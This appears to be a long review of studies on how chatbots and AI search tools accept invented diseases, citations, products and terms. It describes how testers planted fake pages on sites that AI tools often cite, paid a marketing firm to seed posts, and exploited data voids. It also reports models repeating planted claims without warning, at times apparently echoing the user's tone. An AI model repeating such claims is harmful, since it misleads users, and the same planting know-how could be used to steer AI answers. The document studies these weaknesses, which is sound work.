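Osmanovic Thunström guesses, and hopes, that reviewers have stopped other papers that cited bixonimania, but she cannot find out because a rejected citation leaves no public trace. One published citation therefore cannot show how often researchers and reviewers let a source through unread. Audits of references to nonexistent papers give a better idea of the scale, because whoever cited those papers cannot have read them.

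Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. About one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one nonexistent paper, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the team flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references in total, or roughly one in 24,000.

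Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a much higher rate. They searched large databases of academic work for the titles of 111 million references and measured the share with no match. Typing errors and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, so they used the share from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal papers, or about one in 370. They estimated that the four collections they studied contained 146,932 nonexistent references for 2025 alone.

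Both audits found a steep rise. Some of the gap between their figures comes from timing, because the *Lancet* figure includes 2023, when the problem was still small. Method probably accounts for much of the rest. The *Lancet* team skipped references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They also estimated how many of the references they flagged were truly fake, but not how many fakes they missed, according to Practical Neurology. Their total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues can tell how many more references fail to match than before, but not which ones are fake.

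Zhao and colleagues also measured how well reviewers catch these references. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. So *Cureus* was much like other journals in failing to catch bixonimania.

Neither audit would have caught the bixonimania citation, because the preprint was a real document with a real title and only its contents were false. Zhao and colleagues consider real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for a more common problem than nonexistent sources, and harder to detect. Their procedure would also miss a nonexistent paper that is cited often enough. To avoid false alarms, they accept a title that matches no record if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. They report that a growing number of nonexistent titles already appear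 on Google Scholar as references in other papers.

They worry that future models will learn these references in training. An experiment by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, suggests that this is not yet a major source of the problem. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was one the researchers had already identified as fake. The models invented a nonexistent paper in 55.4% of responses overall, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%, but they almost never reproduced the fakes already in print.

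Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, and declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented the paper in 21.3% of cases. Declining is the right response for a model that does not know the answer and cannot look it up.

### How good a test it was

Bixonimania worked as a demonstration for students. It showed that an invented disease could get into several commercial chatbots and a medical journal, and one clear example is enough to show that this can happen. It was not designed to measure how often this happens or to compare chatbots.

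That would have required Osmanovic Thunström to ask every chatbot the same questions in the same words, and to ask each one many times, because answers vary by chance. If a chatbot mentions the disease in 30% of conversations, a single conversation has a 70% chance of missing it, but the chance that ten in a row all miss it is less than 3%. The false colour code that Bronder planted for Claude Opus 5 succeeded only half as often in a rerun four days later. A change in ChatGPT's answer after a few days is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had changed anything.

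The test also lacked control entities. A second invented eye disease, kept off the internet, would have shown how readily each chatbot describes a disease it has no information about. A real, newly named condition supported by one paper would have shown whether a chatbot that rejected bixonimania was assessing its sources or rejecting anything unfamiliar.

The jokes made the hoax safer and the failures more embarrassing, but they also make successes harder to interpret. A chatbot could reject the preprints because of the reference to the USS Enterprise, without necessarily detecting that every source leads back to one untraceable university. Somebody who planted a fake disease to sell a cure would leave the jokes out, so success on bixonimania would be poor evidence that a chatbot could resist a serious attempt.

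Publicity has spoiled the term as a test. After Nature's report, several chatbots began to give the correct answer. Articles explaining the hoax had filled the data void, and bixonimania acquired its own Wikipedia page. A chatbot that calls the disease fake today may be weighing its sources well or repeating the news. A model released since then could answer correctly about bixonimania and still present another invented disease as real if a blog described it.

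A wrong answer about bixonimania would still be informative, since a chatbot would have to miss or ignore many corrections to give one. For any other purpose, testers need new names. They can publish their questions and results while keeping the names secret, at least until they finish testing, but each name will probably stop being useful soon after it becomes public.

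## Fakes planted on the open web to test AI search

In April 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published nine articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented way to reduce bubbles in fuel tanks in near-weightless conditions. They then asked ten AI search tools about it every day for a week. Eight cited the articles (Liu, Hong and colleagues, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). These were all four English-language tools in the study (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and four of the six Chinese tools (Doubao, Kimi, Wenxin and Yuanbao). DeepSeek and Qwen did not cite them.

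This experiment avoided several weaknesses of the bixonimania hoax. Before publishing anything, Liu and colleagues asked all ten tools about the protocol, and none could give any specific facts about it. They asked every tool the same questions daily. They also wrote traceable details into the articles, such as a 94.7% reduction in bubbles and a white paper from the nonexistent Stellar Orbit Fluid Dynamics Institute.

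The researchers chose where to publish based on which sites the tools cited. In March they had put 120 ordinary questions to the tools and recorded 17,211 citations, many of them to a small number of sites. The top 20 sites accounted for 70.8% of citations by Wenxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, but 20.5% of those by DeepSeek. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites. For each tool, the researchers picked the highest-ranked site that would take their posts, which gave them nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. All nine articles about the protocol came from one team, so it was still a single-source claim.

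The table counts answers about the protocol from the day each tool first cited one of the articles.

| Tool | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Doubao | 35 | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37.1% | 0% |
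| ChatGPT | 20 | 35.0% | 10.0% |

These rates leave out the days before a tool found the articles, and the two tools that never found them. Over the whole week, and including two other topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

A citation is weak evidence of credulity. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of its 35 answers without repeating any of the planted details. Repeating a detail does not prove credulity either, because Liu and colleagues did not record whether answers treated the protocol as real. An answer that gave the 94.7% figure but warned that it came from an institute with no other trace online would still have counted as a success for the fake. The experiment measured how easily a stranger can get text into an answer, which is necessary but not sufficient for fooling the user.

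### The topics that mostly failed

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, wrote that the other two topics "mostly didn't land". One was an opinion topic, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers published articles on it that included an invented report that AI tools already complete 91.3% of the tasks junior developers used to do. The other was an invented product, the Polar Coordinate Split Ergonomic Mechanical Keyboard.

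Only three of the ten tools cited the articles on each topic. Among the English-language tools, only Perplexity cited the opinion articles, and none cited the keyboard articles. Even after a tool started citing the articles, planted details appeared in only 3 of 85 answers about programmers and 4 of 85 about the keyboard.

The planted articles about AI and programming jobs competed with many existing articles on the subject. The keyboard was as new as the protocol, but the questions about it were requests for buying advice, and real keyboards probably made up most of the answers. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

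In a follow-up, the researchers made up ten more things and published three posts about each, on Sohu, YouTube and the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, the three sites that had worked best in the first experiment. Nine of the ten, including a smart door latch and a toy, appeared in at least one tool's answers. The most successful, a fictitious photography project, appeared in answers from eight tools. The tenth, a scented storage box, appeared in none, apparently because the tools misread its name or turned it into something else. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. DeepSeek cited none of the ten. Because the researchers chose sites that had already worked, the follow-up shows how well planting works for somebody who knows where to publish.

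### Where a page sits

Liu and colleagues also compared sites by writing matching pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that the tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the tools picked up the article on the frequently cited site first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up. On a self-hosted WordPress blog, even 40 posts brought no citation within a week.

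Publishing more posts on a favoured site did raise the number of citations. An invented backpack with one post on Sohu received 24, and an invented brain chip with 20 posts received 128. Each number of posts was tested with a different object, so the object may account for some of the difference. The researchers collected only 50 answers about each object, so some answers about the chip must have cited several of the posts. The same people wrote all 20 posts, but to a reader, several citations look like agreement between sources.

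Some tools took longer to stop citing a fake than to start. Doubao cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles on the first day after publication. The researchers deleted every article after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing them on the fifteenth.

Liu and colleagues also found 13 companies advertising "generative engine optimization", which means getting a client's material into AI answers. They paid one of them $14 to promote PedoSAT, an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the company had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. One purchase is not enough to estimate the success rate of these services.

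### One page, usually without a warning

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring credulity by checking whether the answers expressed any doubt. They made up 56 claims and published a single page about each. About a fifth of the claims introduced new terms for fake entities, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", supposedly spaces where no sensors or tracking systems operate. Most of the others planted false facts about real subjects, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red.

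Twenty-five days after publishing the pages, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always with a link beside the text that drew on it. As in the Fudan experiments, the choice of site made a large difference.

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
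| A site over six years old, already in Google's index | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site that the researchers submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new site left for search engines to discover | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of Gemini's drop from 78% to 14% could be sensible caution about new sites, since an old site is slightly better evidence than a new one. But the zeros probably occurred mainly because no search engine had found the pages, so even a credulous model would not have seen them.

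Guerra and colleagues also wrote most of the pages to suit AI search, with statistics, citations and a summary near the top. They compared these with ten pages without these features and found no clear difference. Their sample was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

Of the 149 answers that used a planted page's content, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning or any other sign of doubt, such as calling the claim unverified. The other 109 were 22% of all the answers in the study. Only one planted page supported each claim, so a short note that the claim appeared to rest on a single page would usually have been true and useful.

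The user's tone changed how often such a note appeared. Models expressed doubt in 16% of these answers when the question was neutral, 25% when it was excited and 41% when it was sceptical. ChatGPT did so in 7 of 13 answers to sceptical questions, against 3 of 14 to neutral ones. However, a sceptical tone did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answer. Some of the effect may be sycophancy, since a model that merely echoed the user's mood would behave the same way. Whatever the cause, a sceptical tone helps only users who already have doubts, as does asking whether bixonimania is real.

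### Pizza and hot dogs

Journalists and marketers have run similar tests with simpler setups. In January 2026 Lily Ray, a search consultant, published an AI-generated blog post about a Google "core update" (a periodic change to how Google ranks pages) that had never happened, a test described in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). The post included the detail that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, presented the update as real. When asked about the pizza, AI Overviews repeated that detail too and connected it to real trouble Google's AI had with pizza questions in 2024.

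ChatGPT also picked up the story, but it told the user that the announcement did not match Google's formal communications. This is close to ideal behaviour, because a genuine announcement should appear in those communications.

Ray wondered whether an established reputation in the search industry had helped the post. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, tried the same thing on a personal site that got very few visitors from search. He published a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating it, but Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was not. Search engines can crawl a site regularly even if it has few readers, which may be why Germain's single page succeeded where 40 posts on a WordPress blog had failed.

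Claude's answer is hard to interpret because it may have found the ranking and recognised a joke, or its search may never have returned the page. A similar case is easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* describes a parody paper about mitochondria that mentions "Kyloren syndrome", named after the *Star Wars* villain Kylo Ren. Google's AI Overview presented the syndrome as real. Perplexity did not cite the paper, although it did discuss Kylo Ren's possible psychological problems. ChatGPT noted that the name appears "in a satirical context" and gave the paper's title. It must have had some information about the paper to do that, so its answer, unlike Perplexity's, is evidence of judgement.

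Ray became interested in the problem because of a fake that nobody seems to have planted. In 2025 Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", citing two marketing agencies' blogs. Both had published AI-generated articles about an update that never happened, and the story then spread to other sites. Ray thinks one program invents a detail (hallucination), automated sites copy it, and the next program accepts the copies as true (credulity).

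Ray concludes that AI search mistakes repetition for consensus. The made-up 2025 update fits that conclusion, but the pizza story does not, because AI Overviews accepted it from one page. If a tool accepts a claim from a single source, the fact that it also accepts the claim from ten sources is not evidence that the repetition made a difference.

Ray also gives an example of a tool choosing its sources more carefully. When asked about a real core update of March 2026, GPT-5.4, the ChatGPT model then available to paying users, went through six rounds of reasoning. It added the names of two recognised experts on such updates to its searches and restricted some searches to sites where one of them publishes, which would have kept most invented updates out of the answer. The free version did not select its sources as carefully, and by Ray's figures about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users were on the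 free tier at the time.

### The company that sold paperweights

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) gave AI tools several stories that contradicted one another, whereas the tests so far mostly gave them one. Mateusz Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking how AI tools describe a brand, and his article recommends that software. He found, roughly, that AI tools are easy to mislead about brands, which is the result that would help Ahrefs most.

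Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei and built a website for it that listed one paperweight at $8,251. He then asked eight AI products 56 questions, many of which contained false assumptions, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

Next he added a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) to the Xarumei site. It denied various rumours and declined to give figures for sales or production. He also published three other accounts of the company:

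- A blog post gave Xarumei 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California, a city as fictional as the university that Osmanovic Thunström had placed there for bixonimania.
- On Reddit, a supposed insider named the founder as Robert Martinez and put the workshop in Seattle.
- An "investigation" on Medium exposed some of these claims as false, then introduced a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a workshop in Portland, Oregon.

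He asked the 56 questions again and graded the answers himself.

| Product | With only the Xarumei site online | With the FAQ and the three stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | 53 or 54 of 56 answers correct | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers and repeated planted claims in under 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often declined to treat the brand as real | Repeated planted claims in nearly 40% of answers |
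| Google AI Mode | Often declined to treat the brand as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | About 40% of answers wrong, some through confusion with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated planted claims in nearly 40% of answers |
| Grok 4 | Mixed correct answers with invented artisans and rare stones | Merged several of the stories into one account |
| Copilot | Handled neutral questions but not leading ones | Blended all three stories |
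| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Maintained that the brand did not exist | Maintained that the brand did not exist |

Makosiewicz calls Perplexity "fully manipulated", which is a strong description of a product that repeated planted claims in fewer than 40% of its answers. Still, Gemini's answers changed strikingly after the stories appeared, from expressing doubt that Xarumei existed to naming Jennifer Lawson as its founder without mentioning any doubt.

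The Medium article was the most effective of the three. When asked about the workshop in Nova City, Gemini answered that this location was fictional and that the company was really in Portland, using one of Makosiewicz's inventions to correct another. Exposing a falsehood normally earns a writer some trust because it takes knowledge or effort, but Makosiewicz needed neither because he had also written the falsehood.

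In Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*, Roger Montti objects that Xarumei's "official" website was as fictional as the stories planted about the company. A real company leaves traces such as reviews, links and years of mentions by other people. Xarumei had none, so a tool had no evidence that the website was more reliable than the Medium article, and no true account of the company existed. Montti also counts 49 of the 56 questions as leading. Many asked for specifics that the FAQ withheld and the planted stories supplied. On this view, the tools picked the pages that answered the question, whether or not those pages were true.

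Most of this is right, and it removes the basis for Makosiewicz's claim that AI prefers lies to the truth. But it doesn't excuse the answers. The stories gave the company two different founders and three different locations, and a tool could detect the conflict without knowing which page was official. Naming Jennifer Lawson as the founder without mentioning the conflict is credulous even if no true answer exists. The two ChatGPT models had access to the same web and mostly attributed their answers to the FAQ, so an AI tool could evidently do better.

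Montti's defence of Perplexity is less convincing. He suggests that it correctly identified Xarumei as not a brand and treated the name as a misspelling of Xiaomi. That might be reasonable for an unfamiliar name on its own, but the questions were about paperweights, and Xiaomi makes phones.

Montti and Makosiewicz agree that Claude never repeated a planted story but apparently never used the website either, so its perfect record provides little evidence about how it weighs sources. If Xarumei had been a real new company, the same answers would have been false rejections.

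### Search and judgement in one score

Claude's result is an extreme case of a problem with every test on the open web. When a fake doesn't make it into the final answer, the answer seldom shows whether the search system didn't return it or the model rejected it. A tool with a poor search index can therefore look less credulous than one with an excellent index, because it returns fewer fakes.

In a side experiment on ordinary pages, Guerra and colleagues found from ChatGPT's search logs that it cited only 229 of the roughly 9,600 pages it retrieved. Even their warning rate of 26.8% is therefore an imperfect measure of judgement, because it covers only answers in which a model used the planted page. Excluding answers in which a model read the page but left it out as unreliable would make the models look more credulous than they are.

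A tester can separate search from judgement by recording what the search returned, or by giving the model the page directly. The second method is simpler, but it doesn't test the product people use.

Selective publication also makes hoaxes look more successful than they are, because a blogger whose hoax fails will probably never mention it. In Guerra and colleagues' study, 69% of answers contained nothing from the planted page, and all 15 pages on the least visible sites failed. Someone who had tested only those 15 could have concluded that AI search was immune. The hot-dog ranking and the pizza story are good evidence that one page can be enough to fool AI search, but not of how often that happens.

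The harmless subjects also limit what the tests can show. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety from all their experiments, and Guerra and colleagues dropped an invented medical regimen in case anybody tried it. These were the right decisions, but they mean that neither study can show whether the tools are more cautious when a mistake could hurt somebody. A tool might reasonably require less evidence for an imaginary photography project than for a drug.

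### Google's response

Google now treats some planting as spam. By June 2026, its spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). Southern draws on a Cornell Tech paper to explain why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source.

In the $14 purchase, the company posted from existing accounts that had previously covered unrelated businesses, and a reader of any one post could not have told that somebody had paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across posts, such as near-identical text on several sites within minutes, or an account that abruptly changes subject. Nobody yet knows how many honest marketing campaigns such a filter would catch by mistake. Google's rules apply only to Google, and a post that breaks them can stay on Medium or Sohu, where other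 companies' tools can find it.

When the BBC asked about the hot-dog ranking, Google blamed data voids. It said that very few people would ever search for the subject and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Ray, writing in Search Engine Journal, considers this a poor excuse for a product that had been public for two years and had billions of users.

The experiments give Google's explanation some support. Planted opinions about programming jobs, a widely covered subject, did much worse than the Cactus Gravity Protocol. As an informal check, Guerra and colleagues attached one of their claims to the Epstein files, which are also heavily covered, and the planted page appeared in only one of nine answers.

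But obscurity offers little protection, because whoever plants a fake can also send people to search for it. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a seller who recommends a made-up supplement called Ulvexa on a parents' forum and urges everyone to look it up. Worried parents then search for a word that nobody had searched for before. Voids also appear around popular subjects. Of the five kinds of claim that Guerra and colleagues planted, those tied to a recent news event were the most likely to succeed.

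A data void explains why the search returned only the planted page, but not why the tool presented that page's claim as settled fact. ChatGPT faced the same void with the pizza story and still told the user that something was wrong.

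## Invented terms placed in the prompt

Putting a fake entity in the prompt guarantees that the model receives it, while every test on the open web leaves some doubt about whether the model's search found it. But it is hard to tell whether the model believes what the prompt says about the entity or is only going along with the user.

For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases and had physicians check them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models under three conditions and collected 5,400 answers.

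An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. Suppose a vignette reports a high level of serum neurostatin. An answer explaining that high levels point to nerve damage would count. An answer saying that the model did not recognise the test would not, and neither would one that ignored the test and discussed the patient's other results. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model noticed the fake.

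Rates ran from 50% to 82%. The researchers also tested a one-line caution in the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The caution lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and that of GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%, so the 50% to 82% range must leave out the results with the caution.

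Eyal Klang, a senior author, says in the press release that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", but the average fell by a third. If that is a simple average of the six models, the error rate for the other five fell from about 69% to about 48%, so they still elaborated on the fake nearly half the time after a warning.

In the remaining condition, the researchers set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable word. This made no significant difference, so chance alone did not explain the elaborations. Elaborations were slightly more likely with shorter vignettes.

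A model that elaborates on an invented term can show both credulity and hallucination. For example, it accepts from the note that serum neurostatin exists, then makes up what a high level means, which isn't in the note.

### Later models

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o without a warning but much better with one, and a hospital could have reduced errors more by adding a sentence to the prompt than by choosing between the two models.

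These rates are out of date. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and newer models have replaced both at the frontier. The figures are still useful for comparing prompts, but 66% and 65% are not reliable estimates for today's chatbots.

Two studies from 2026 include somewhat newer models. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026, without web search. They put something invented into 45 of the questions, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. The share of answers to those 45 questions that expressed some uncertainty ranged from 8.9% for Llama 3.3 to 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

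Software counted an answer as uncertain if it contained any of 36 kinds of hedging phrase. This measure is rough because an answer can hedge about one thing while accepting the invented term without question. Two people judged a sample of 50 answers for hedging and agreed on 44.

Allaf and Ozcan found some kind of hallucination in 89.8% of all 500 answers, mostly references that they could not verify. By their own classification, which nobody else has validated, only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. These serious errors appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element and in 5 of the 275 other answers. Part of that difference is true by definition, because the main type of serious error was describing a nonexistent treatment protocol, and the researchers looked for it only where they had planted a fake. Serious errors were about as common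 when the fake was hidden among real details (24.8%) as when the question was about the fake itself (29.0%).

The other study, Jung and Gonen's benchmark of invented terms and names, tested 23 models in all, including four versions of Google's Gemini. The table shows how often each Gemini version treated an invented technical term as real.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
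|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

The newest version did no better than the oldest. But the high rates in the second column probably overstate the problem, because some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", have an obvious literal meaning. Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains the term as a rash caused by levamisole has made a sensible guess, though it should still present it as a guess.

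Models that think at length before answering were no safer. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly accepted 4.1% of the terms when asked whether they existed, but explained 54.8% of them when asked what they meant. At the medium setting, those figures fell to 2.4% and 41.0%, so more reasoning helped a little. Size didn't reliably help either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama explained 50.9% of the terms and the 8-billion-parameter one explained 26.4%.

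A response that declines to answer a question can still contain invented facts. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses by hand and found false information about related subjects in 17.2% of them. When asked where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" took place, one model described it as not widely known, then invented a collision at Los Angeles airport.

### Trials of nonsense drugs and bowling balls

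A vignette only asserts that a thing exists, but Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, supplied what looked like scientific evidence. They started with 203 questions about whether a treatment raises, lowers or does not change some outcome compared with an alternative. Each came with reports of the clinical trials needed to answer it, about two on average. The questions were based on published reviews of those trials, so experts had already answered them.

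The researchers then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports, leaving everything else the same. The substitute was a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real treatment for something else, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models answered the questions, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. "Uncertain" was always an acceptable answer.

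Without the trial reports, the models' answers showed some doubt about the substitutes. With the reports, the answers were much the same as for the original treatments, whatever the substitute was. No model refused to answer. GPT-5-mini, which had also made the substitutions for the researchers, had refused to write three of the poison versions but answered questions about all the finished ones.

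Accepting the evidence for blirbex is reasonable. The nonsense words are in effect invented drug names, and an unfamiliar name is a weak reason for doubt. A randomised trial is also much better evidence than a blog post.

A careful reader might accept blirbex as a treatment, at least provisionally, after a couple of favourable trials. A bowling ball is so unlikely to treat an illness that similar results should make the reader doubt the trials instead. The models responded to both in much the same way.

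The questions asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so repeating the studies' reported results was a literally correct answer. Mo and colleagues accept that following the supplied text is usually desirable, and they do not prescribe how a model should respond in every case. But a model can answer the literal question and add that mustard gas is a poison. The researchers also collected free-form answers, which left room for such a remark, but the models seldom made one.

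In their written reasoning, the models occasionally objected to the absurdities. One noted that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. Another model instead guessed that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, absorbable material. A third planned to subtract the percentage in the standard group from the percentage in the "ladder" group, without commenting on the word "ladder". When the substitute was a poison and the reports were present, the models showed no awareness that anything was wrong in up to 80% of answers.

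The researchers also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processed trials of a toaster. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to tell treatments from objects. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the toaster as a treatment. Putting the word into unrelated sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so the model was responding to the account of the toaster as a treatment and not just to medical language. This case study covers one word in one model, but it suggests that a coherent document can override what a model learned in training about a familiar thing. This should be even easier with an invented name, because the model has learned nothing about it that would need overriding.

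Instructing the models to be sceptical made them answer "uncertain" more often. But no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was as much as 13 percentage points higher for substitutes than for the original treatments. With two small models, Mo and colleagues also tried having another model flag suspicious evidence, or showing each small model the answer it had given before reading the trials. Both methods made the models notice more problems in their reasoning, but they usually still followed the evidence.

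### Questions that supply only a name

Some tests give a model only an invented term and a question that treats it as real. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) built *HypoTermQA* by having GPT-3.5 invent terms on 20 popular topics and keeping those for which Google returned no results. They then paired each invented term with real ones in the same question. For example, they paired the "turbo-jump dribble" with the alley-oop, a real basketball move.

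GPT-3.5 answered 5.7% of these questions acceptably and the largest Llama 2 model 5.6%. An acceptable answer had to discuss both terms, use the real one correctly, and either say the invented one didn't exist or admit not knowing it. An answer that left out the invented term failed, but would have passed under Omar and colleagues' rule. This difference can't explain much of the result, since GPT-3.5 left the term out of only 5.1% of its answers. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

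A more public example came in April 2025, when people discovered that Google's AI Overviews would explain a made-up saying if they typed it in with the word "meaning" added. It explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as a warning that nobody falls for the same trick twice. Nobody had planted a page about the saying, so the user's query was its only source.

The explanation is a rather good interpretation of the words, and a person asked about the same phrase might well suggest something similar. The error was to present the saying as one that people use, a factual claim that only evidence of its use could support.

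### How a model recognises a name

Models have an internal signal that tracks, at least roughly, whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

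Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best "unknown" feature detected unknown entities of all four kinds. It was active for the invented name "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features influence answers, the researchers strengthened them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller of two Gemma models decline nearly every time. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's influence made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had only a slight effect overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe.

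The "unknown" feature appears to work by interrupting recall. Certain parts of the model normally retrieve facts connected with a name, and the feature reduced their attention to the name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The researchers also set the features to a very high strength, about twice that of the model's total activity at that point, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they do in an ordinary answer.

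Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude in 2025, after tracing how the model's features affect one another. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits override that default. They sometimes do so by mistake, and Claude then answers a question it should have declined.

This suggests two possible explanations for the vignette results, although neither group of researchers tested clinical notes. The more likely one seems to be that a vignette doesn't trigger the model's habit of declining. Developers train models to decline direct questions about unfamiliar things, but a vignette asks about a patient, and the model can write plenty about the patient's other symptoms. The other is that an invented medical term triggers recognition because its parts, such as "serum" or "neuro", are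 familiar. However, the parts of "Turquoise Submarine" are familiar too, and Gemma's "unknown" feature still responded to it.

Under either explanation, these features track familiarity rather than existence. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features responded to them more often, as expected. These features would probably respond the same way to a real disease named last month and a fake one invented this morning. To tell them apart, a model needs information about where the names came from.

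### Credulity or cooperation

Someone who mentions a laboratory test in a patient's notes is usually a good source on whether it exists. Doctors very rarely make up tests, so a model that assumes an unfamiliar one is real will nearly always be right. Omar and colleagues' vignettes contain only the exceptions, such as the invented test serum neurostatin. On this view, it was sensible for the models to trust the person who wrote the notes.

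That is a fair defence of accepting the name, but not of explaining the result. The note gives no hint of what a high level of neurostatin means, so even a junior doctor who trusted the note completely would have to look the test up. The defence is therefore stronger against the GPT-5 figure, which includes answers that merely adopted the detail, than against the original rates, which count elaborations.

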